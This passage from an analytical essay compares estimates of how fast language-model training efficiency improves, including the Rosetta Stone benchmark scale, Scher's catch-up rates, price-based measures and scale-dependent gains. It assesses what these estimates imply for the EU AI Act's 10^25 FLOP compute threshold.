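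Ho and colleagues also excluded models trained by distillation because they expected them to follow a different scaling law. This was sensible for fitting a formula, but distillation is one of the least compute-intensive ways to copy a capability, so their estimate probably understates how quickly others can catch up.

The tests changed over the period as well. Early models usually trained only on the text that came with each benchmark, while later ones first trained on much larger collections of other text. Developers also changed how they cleaned text, how they split it into tokens, and how much preceding text a model could see when predicting the next token. Ho and colleagues argue that these changes are too small to explain their result, since a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. But in one experiment, splitting words into smaller pieces lowered perplexity by about 30%,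 as much as three years of progress. Such a switch happens once, so it would distort the estimate for the years around it more than the long-run average. Ho and colleagues also roughly estimate that longer contexts alone may have contributed 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

They could not separate better data from better algorithms either. This hardly matters for a compute threshold, because both can reduce the number of operations a developer needs. The scale of the models matters more, since about 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is a thousand times below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so using the estimate for models near the threshold means extrapolating well beyond most of the data.

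### Compute and algorithms grew together

The main statistical difficulty is that newer models had both better methods and more compute. An estimate is possible only because researchers still train small models every year. If every model from 2022 were larger than every model from 2018, no regression could separate the effect of size from that of better methods. Even with the small models, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the two contributions are hard to disentangle.

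Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the problem remains even among models from the same year. Ho and colleagues' formula assigns the same efficiency to every developer in a given year, whether a leading company or a university group. In practice, some developers have better methods than others, and developers know roughly how good their own methods are, for instance from smaller experiments, before they decide how much to spend on training. The amount of compute or data they use may therefore depend on the quality of their methods, which the regression does not measure.

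To show what follows, Whitfill simplifies the formula until only data matter:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

The last term contains ε, the amount by which one developer's methods are better or worse than the trend for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β, the same quantity as b above. A regression that leaves out ε can go wrong in either direction:

- If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression gives data some of the credit that belongs to the methods. It makes β too large and the rate of progress too small.
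- If developers with better methods use less data, because they can win without it, β comes out too small and the rate too large. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are so good that it can beat xAI with a modest amount of data. If it cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more.

Whitfill then ran simulations with the dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave an estimate of only 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact size of the error depends on how much he assumed developers differ, so the simulations mainly show that the error could be large.

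To gauge the direction of the real error, Whitfill compares exponents. Other researchers found that β was about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithm fixed, where this bias cannot arise. Ho and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the estimate may overstate progress by a factor of about nine.

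The factor applies to the growth rate, so a gain of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×, and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold. The compute needed for a given capability would take about 20 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so fixed thresholds would hardly erode.

A threefold total is difficult to believe, because it is less than what Ho and colleagues attribute to the Transformer alone and much less than the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation. The comparison of exponents is also weaker than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues held the method fixed in their experiments too, and their exponent of 0.05 for compute is almost exactly the one implied by Ho and colleagues' regression. The exponents in the Chinchilla work are probably larger partly because its formula includes the floor E, so they describe only the loss above the floor.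 Ho and colleagues doubted that the lack of a floor in their own regression explained the gap, because adding one barely changed their exponents, but they could not estimate the floor well. They preferred the explanation that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two scaling laws have similar slopes, so the data can hardly distinguish them.

Whitfill's equations give a further reason for doubt. If the regression makes β too small, it also makes β_year too large, by the error in β times the yearly growth in the logarithm of data. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, β_year would be too large by 0.33 times that growth. Ho and colleagues' β_year is only 0.036, so if data had grown by more than about 12% a year, the true value would be negative, meaning that algorithms had been getting worse. Training sets grew much faster than that between the small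 text collections of 2012 and GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. So, at least in this simplified model, something besides selection must account for most of the gap. Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

His more general point still holds despite these objections. The direction of the bias is unknown, and collecting more models of the same kind would not remove it. The closest thing to a reply is an article that Ho and Whitfill jointly wrote for Epoch AI in November 2025 on whether AI could speed up its own development. They argued that the debate rested on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments were the best way to improve the evidence. In an experiment, researchers can choose the algorithm and the amount of compute independently, so better algorithms are not systematically paired with larger or smaller training runs.

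## Efficiency estimates for models since 2023

The 3× figure leaves out post-training and distillation, so it is a doubtful estimate for newer models. In four analyses published between November 2025 and February 2026, estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3× to about 60×.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Tracking efficiency over several years requires a measure of capability that stays useful for that long. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, rarely do, because models reach near-perfect scores on most of them within years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. They range from WinoGrande, a 2019 test of whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, to FrontierMath, a collection of advanced maths problems. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also led the study behind the 3× figure. Google DeepMind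 funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there.

They assumed that one number, C, describes the capability of each model, and one number, D, the difficulty of each benchmark. The score then depends on the gap:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope α differs between benchmarks and controls how fast scores rise with capability. The values of C, D and α are those that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, because other models tested on both sets link them. Each model needed scores on at least four benchmarks.

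The resulting scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. A single score misses some differences between models. For example, Claude models did better on a coding test than the formula predicts and worse on a test that uses images. But the scale agrees fairly well with a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. A linear fit from the capability score to the logarithm of that length explains 85% of the variation.

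To get from capability to efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues added training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F, and the saving is

g = e^(Δb / k)

Estimating k is hard because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which is what made the older regressions so uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimated k only from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, the compute changes while the methods stay the same, which comes close to an experiment. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about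 0.39 units of capability.

They then calculated b for each model that had advanced the capability frontier, excluding those they knew to be distilled. It rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. If better methods contributed 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained each year, growing compute must have contributed the other 0.25, which takes about 4.5× more compute a year. That is reasonably close to the 4× growth in training runs that Heim and Koessler report.

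However, the estimated rate depends on which family k comes from. It is 5× a year with k from LLaMA alone, 4× with k from Llama 2, and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. The k for Llama 3.1 is only 0.12, against 0.18 and 0.20 for the older families, and a low k raises the rate in two ways. Growing compute explains less of the progress at the frontier, so Δb rises from 0.30 with LLaMA's k to 0.40 with Llama 3.1's. Each unit of Δb is also equivalent to more compute, because matching it by scaling alone would take a larger run.

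Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. Distillation could explain it, since small models that learn from a large one perform unusually well for their own training compute, but as far as they know Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to drop it. Including the uncertainty in each family, the estimates range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. They are based on three lines with four points each, which is little data for such an important constant.

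Their other ways of finding k give very different rates, depending on how they divide improvements between compute and time. Fitting a single line through every model with a compute estimate gives k = 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). That k is probably too high, because the fit attributes to compute some improvements that came from better methods. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20× a year (7× to 40×). Its yearly gain of 0.37 units implies a k of about 0.12, roughly half the other value.

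The estimated rate also depends on which models are tracked. The 6× rate is for the most capable models at each date. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whose developers got the most out of their compute regardless of the size of the run. The rate for these models was 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×. A developer trying to match an old capability with compute below a threshold is more like the developers of these models than those of the largest ones.

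In an appendix, they also estimated the rate without the formula, by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. They divided capability into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to the record-low compute in each. The ten bands gave reductions from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trusted this method less, partly because single pairs of releases can produce absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

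### The cheapest model at each level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relies mainly on this direct comparison. Aaron Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it in December 2025. MIRI advocates restrictions on AI development, and evidence that capabilities spread quickly to smaller training runs strengthens the case for strict restrictions. Scher published his data and code, though, and publicly answered critics.

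He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten benchmarks, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65), he listed the models that had reached it and kept those that had used less training compute than any before them. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope is the catch-up rate for that level.

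Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line. Their rates range from 2.1× to almost 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, weighting each level by how far he trusted it. This gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Most of the difference between 16× and 57× comes from the level at an index score of 45, which has the highest rate. Its line falls by a factor of about 300 over less than seven months of data. Without this level, the weighted average drops to about 25×.

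Scher also gave zero weight to scores of 50 and above, which include the slowest of the twelve levels. The rates there were 2.1×, 11× and 5.7×. Excluding them was reasonable, since each line joins just two models released within two months of each other. The four lowest levels all start from GPT-4, because the data contain no weaker model from before March 2023 with both a compute estimate and an index score. GPT-4 scored 21.5, so it probably used far more compute than a score of 5 required. The lines for the lowest levels therefore start too high, which makes progress look faster. Scher gave those levels less weight, but not zero.

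Taking earlier work into account, Scher expected compute requirements to fall about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, rather than adopting 16× or 60× as his final view. Across that interval, a capability first reached at 10^26 FLOP could take from five months to more than three years to need less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Objections to the 60× figure

The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, in the comments under Scher's post. He first argued that the result was mainly due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, making any later model look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah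 withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause, but noted that the fall was still considerable for removing so few models.

The missing closed models are harder to deal with. Companies such as OpenAI rarely disclose training compute, so Scher used only models with reasonably reliable compute estimates. He conceded that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute. Including it would have made the line for that level less steep. Shah agreed that the gap was a weakness but expected it to bias the estimate downwards in most cases. The bias can go either way, because leaving out an efficient model makes the line fall too steeply if the model belongs at the start and too slowly if it belongs at the end.

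Another problem is that the method keeps only the record lows. If Epoch AI overestimates a model's compute, the model usually drops out of the analysis, but if it underestimates the compute, the model can set the record and distort the whole trend line. Scher found that such underestimates for a few models had produced a rate of about 200× in an early version, and he corrected the ones he found. Shah also pointed to EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, as a key point in one of the steepest lines, and said he couldn't explain its score.

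Shah also argued that the later models have advantages unrelated to efficiency:

- Developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and more test questions leak into the training text over time.
- Newer models are more likely to reason at length before answering, so they replace some training compute with extra computation at the time of use.

Scher accepted the point about tests as an important limitation. The Rosetta Stone paper provides some evidence on its size by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report results on with ones they ignore. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. At k = 0.168, 0.12 units are equivalent to about a doubling of training compute. A one-off doubling would not explain the difference between 3× and 16× a year, although developers may also tune for tests they don't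 report on.

On reasoning, Scher replied that running a model costs little compared with the harm it might do, citing an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thought current models were far from the point where such costs stop mattering, so it made more sense to look at the useful tasks they can already do, where running costs do matter. Scher's choice is the right one for a law that counts only training compute. If a developer can reach a capability by training less and running the model longer, the threshold misses that model just as it would if the training algorithm had improved.

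Despite their differences, Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, already under the EU threshold. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah, taking the data at face value for the forecast, predicted 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less than DeepSeek used. That date has passed, but a fair check would need the index as it stood in 2025, since Scher expected its mix of tests to change. Shah warned that this kind of forecast overstates what he would call catch-up progress, though he agreed that 3× a year is too low an estimate for it.

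### What falling prices imply

Researchers can use prices to estimate efficiency without knowing how much compute was used to train a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token than an older model but more per answer.

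They then regressed the logarithm of this price on test score and date. Among models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, the price of a given score fell by about 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' parameters, so providers have little room for a mark-up. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 4.7× on a set of competition maths problems. Adjusted for cheaper chips, the rates were 3.2× (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×).

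The chip adjustment is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43 because they assumed that the cost of a given performance falls 30% a year. They cite an Epoch AI article whose title gives an improvement in performance per dollar of around 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would raise the results to about 3.5× and 3.6×. The choice of models affects the results much more. Across all the open-weight models in the data, including those that offered no improvement on price or score, the adjusted rate was 1.9× for the maths problems and 0.85× for the science questions, the latter being a slight increase in cost. Both results are consistent with no change. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed. The leading models are the relevant ones for a threshold, because a single efficient developer is enough to bring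 a capability below it.

Prices also fell faster for better models. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7.

Prices are of limited use for assessing training-compute thresholds, mainly because they reflect inference, not training. Under the balance of parameters and data that the Chinchilla work recommends, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so a model that needs a third of the operations per token would need only about a ninth of the training compute. But developers often train a small model on far more text than this balance calls for, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-8B, so that it will be cheap to run. A falling price can therefore accompany a large saving in training compute or no saving at all.

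This makes the match with the older 3× estimate less reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives halving times of about 8 months for the price-based estimate, 7½ months for the older one and 6 months for a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the older estimate concerns the operations needed to train a model, and the price-based one the operations needed to use it, so the two could agree by accident.

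### Anson Ho's estimate

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this literature, including his own papers, in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He based the estimate on judgement instead of a formula, and says it might change from one day to the next.

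The case for a rate well above 3× depends mostly on gains from post-training. Ho cites his earlier finding that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and maths tests. He also lists an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves efficiency 3× a year. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training gives 9×, which is close to Ho's figure. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate, and Ho doesn't take it seriously as evidence.

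Ho believes progress is rapid because different methods keep finding several-fold gains in language models and image recognition, and comparisons of individual models give similar results. He doubts this is a coincidence. But the estimates are less independent than they seem. The Rosetta Stone paper and Scher's post both use Epoch AI's compute figures, and *The Price of Progress* uses its benchmark results. Mistakes in the shared compute data, like those Scher found, would distort both estimates of training efficiency. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says no particular number deserves much confidence.

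Ho also sees reasons for a lower estimate. He thinks tuning for benchmarks somewhat inflates the measured gains, and he is uneasy about a rate as high as 10× because model designs have changed little since GPT-2.

### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Models | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Capability on the 38-benchmark scale | Most capable models of each date, distilled ones excluded | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
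| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best methods | Capability on the same scale | Models with the highest b of each date | 9× | 3× to 40× across model families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | A band of capability | Models that set a new low for compute | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
| Scher, median | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Models that set a new low for compute, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
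| Scher, weighted mean | Same | Same, scores of 5 to 45 | 57× | 9× to 30,000× across levels |
| Scher, forecast | Same | Models of the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score; counts the cost of running a model | Open-weight models that improved on price or score, 2024–2025 | 3.2× and 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90%, both tests) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Capability in general | A judgement from earlier studies | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

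Much of the spread comes from the difference between frontier and catch-up progress. The 6× rate is for the companies that trained the most capable models. The higher rates come mostly from tracking whoever used the least compute to repeat an earlier result, often with a stronger model to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate to measure what a training run achieves with its own compute. Scher considers this unprincipled for catch-up, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. He is right about catch-up, although including the distilled models only changed the Rosetta Stone result from 6× to 5×. Companies often don't disclose distillation, so the main estimate may include some distilled models anyway.

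The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training. Unlike the older 3× figure, Scher's post and the Rosetta Stone paper measure the performance of finished models, which includes gains from post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. They therefore count some gains from extra compute as efficiency gains. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models, which would make the error small, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. The error will grow if developers use more compute for post-training.

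The EU AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data toward its threshold. If a developer has a strong model write the training text for a small one, the Act counts the compute used to write that text, but Epoch AI's figure would usually leave it out. The compute that the Act counts therefore probably falls more slowly than Scher's figures suggest, though nobody has measured by how much.

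Ho, Denain and colleagues also checked their estimate by comparing models that had used roughly the same compute at different dates. The median gain in capability was about 0.4 units a year. At k = 0.168, that is equivalent to an 11-fold annual saving in compute, close to the 10-fold saving they found at fixed capability. The two approaches must agree if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

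None of the estimates is precise enough to set a legal schedule alone. Among those that measure training compute directly, central values range from 6× to 57× a year, and the 57× depends heavily on one unreliable level of Scher's index. Around 10× a year is a reasonable reading, though 3× and 20× are both quite possible. At 10×, the compute needed for a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would fall to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

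### Is the rate rising?

All of these estimates assume a steady rate, but AI companies now use their own models to do part of the research that makes later models more efficient. If this speeds up the research, g will grow, and projections based on the past rate will be too low.

The capability data show a possible acceleration. When Ho, Denain and colleagues allowed the trend in their scale to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. If compute kept growing as before and k stayed the same, the efficiency gain since then would be about 13× a year instead of 6×. But this is weak evidence of acceleration, because the change fell just short of the doubling they had set as their test, and the same test wrongly detected a change in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. It is also no evidence that AI systems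 caused the faster progress, which they connect to reasoning models, a human invention.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI research by AI would keep speeding itself up. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress accelerates even if companies add no more staff or chips. In their model it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

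- the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which shows how much a given increase in effort achieves;
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable models;
- the increase in capability that comes from greater efficiency.

They measure all three as proportional changes. They quantify the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated and rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration, although they see ample evidence that it has been strengthening. They call the calculation rough, and engineers'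 reports of their own speed-up are a weak measure of how much research gets done.

The dispute over g matters less here than the spread in its estimates suggests. If capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the Rosetta Stone formula, the first and third quantities together depend on Δb, the yearly capability gain at fixed compute, and not on g alone. Taking k from Llama 2 gives a g of 4× and a Δb of 0.26, while taking it from Llama 3.1 gives 20× and 0.40. The logarithm of g more than doubles, but Δb rises by only about half.

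Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stop early. AI systems are likely to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If two processes each use half of the training compute and AI improves only one of them, the total can at most halve. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again unless AI also began to improve the other processes.

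Faster progress doesn't require such feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew about 2× to 3× a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3× a year. Those increases alone could raise or sustain the rate of efficiency gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In that model, improvements can start to compound across generations of AI systems before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without compounding. Regulators therefore can't tell from a high g alone whether it is about to rise.

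AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency within the laboratories among the biggest unknowns, because outside estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024. They ask companies to publish the compute of their newer models, how they divide research spending between staff and chips, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce.

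An acceleration would matter most for capabilities that start far above a threshold. If efficiency improved 6× in the first year and 36× a year after that, the rate would double on a logarithmic scale. The compute needed for a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would then fall below 10^25 in about 14 months, compared with 15 at a constant 6× a year, because most of the fall would happen in the first year. For a capability that first takes 10^27 FLOP, it would take about 21 months instead of 31.

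## Whether the gains reach small training runs

A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP erodes only as fast as methods improve for runs below it, because larger runs are still covered. Most published estimates assume one rate of improvement for runs of every size. If a new method saves a great deal of compute at 10^26 FLOP and almost none at 10^23, the largest developers pull further ahead, while small ones need nearly as much compute as before to reach an old capability.

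### A gain that changes with the size of the run

Earlier studies usually treat the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made it a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with

C / f(C)

A gain is scale-independent if f is the same at every C. For example, a method that halves the compute for a tiny model would also halve it for a huge one. A gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C.

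Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that under each method the loss, minus the floor below which it cannot fall, equals A / C^α. If both methods have the same exponent α, the gain is constant. If the new method has a larger α, its loss falls faster as compute grows, and its gain for a developer who trains with compute C is proportional to

C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for the design that Transformers replaced. The gain from switching to Transformers therefore grows as compute to the power of 0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute.

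To see what this would mean for a threshold, imagine a future method that improves on today's in the same way and is worth a factor of 10 to a developer using 10^25 FLOP:

| Developer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain if equal at every scale | Gain if it grows with scale | Old-method compute it then matches (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10× | 24× | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 10^25 | 10× | 10× | 10^26 |
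| 10^24 | 10× | 4.1× | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^23 | 10× | 1.7× | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 10^22 | 10× | 0.7× | 6.9 × 10^21 |

Either way, a run at the EU threshold can reach a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP. Scale dependence makes a difference for smaller runs. With it, a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP would now take 1.9 × 10^24 rather than 10^24, and a developer with 10^22 FLOP would do better to keep the old method. Most of the direct evidence on whether real improvements behave like this comes from very small models.

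### Modest gains from most inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. They trained versions of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss.

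- Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87×.
- AdamW, a now-standard procedure for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67× over an older one, SGD.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens, gave 1.44×.
- SwiGLU, a change to the function inside each layer, gave 1.17×.
- Different schedules for the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

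These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33× loss of efficiency, not the 3.55× implied by reverting each one separately. The separate gains also implied that a modern Transformer should be 21.7× as efficient as the older design, but the measured figure was 7.9×. They attribute this to the components suiting each other. An older component may perform worse in a modern model than in the model it came from, so swapping one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. Comparing individual training runs, rather than lines fitted to many runs, changes the 1.33× loss to 2.7× and the 7.9× total gain to 5.9×, so the total is under 10× on both measures.

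They then added published estimates for improvements that are hard to test in tiny models: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways to split text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9×, these give about 76×. Ho and colleagues' figure is about 290 times larger.

### Where the large gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by comparing Transformers at several sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design most language models used before Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, using 40 training tokens per parameter and a learning rate tuned for each family.

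To match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute. This is the same comparison as in the ablations. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29× as much compute as the Transformer. Extending the two curves to the compute of typical models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77×. Ho and colleagues had estimated a single gain of 7.2× at all scales, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×.

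The later refinements to the Transformer did not show this pattern. The exponent was 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat that difference as negligible, but if it is real and persists, the gain from those refinements would be roughly two to four times as large at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^15.

They found one more scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. They assumed DeepMind's Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues. The waste is slight at 10^20 FLOP and reaches a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their formula implies a factor of about 46 at 10^25 FLOP. But nobody knows which developers followed the 2020 advice, so the calculation describes a hypothetical developer.

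The reconstructed total for 2023 multiplies three parts:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (parameters and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to equal multiplications. The total corresponds to 2.1× a year and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, untested inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

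### From 10^17 FLOP to the threshold

The main weakness is how far the conclusion extrapolates beyond the experiments. A Transformer with 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 compute level in the reconstruction, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 65,000 times larger, and the EU threshold is 50 million times larger. The curves fit the measured points almost perfectly, but extrapolating this far greatly magnifies any small error in the gap between the exponents. Changing the gap by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The total has also changed with revision. The abstract of the conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every variation tested.

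An earlier extrapolation, the 2020 advice on parameters and data, proved wrong, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error partly to the small models behind it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on predicting large training runs from small ones, cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The LSTM side of the comparison is especially uncertain because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap, as it did for SGD, which researchers long thought was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers until a recent study found settings that made the difference very small.

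Anson Ho, who led the work that produced the 22,000× figure, largely accepted the criticism of it in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He agreed that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few inventions instead of finding new ones. But he objected that the argument rests on one paper and on "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. He also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

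### The old comparison stops mattering

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained a mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, with more compute each time but the same method, the model's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar example to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. A commenter replied that a regression on models of similar size from different years should in principle avoid this error, though its results are very noisy because compute and date are closely linked in the data.

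The relevant baseline for a threshold is the methods in use when lawmakers chose it. The leading language models were already Transformers by the time the EU chose 10^25 FLOP, so switching from LSTMs can't reduce the compute needed to reproduce them. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed therefore can't erode the EU threshold, and neither can the growth of that gain with scale. Erosion depends on the methods developers have found since, and on whether those methods give greater gains in large runs.

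### Newer methods

Mixture-of-experts designs are the most important case, and estimates of their gain disagree. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them and assumed a constant gain of 2×. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated a gain of 7× to 11× and expected it to be largest for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, because smaller models have less capacity to divide among specialised experts. The 7× comes from a comparison at equal compute, and the 11× from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million) and Llama 3.1 405B (30.8 million). Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that these two models also differed in chips and in many other methods.

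*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Forethought, cites two further studies. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but the higher estimate is for the smaller run, so the studies disagree on how large the gain is at a given amount of compute.

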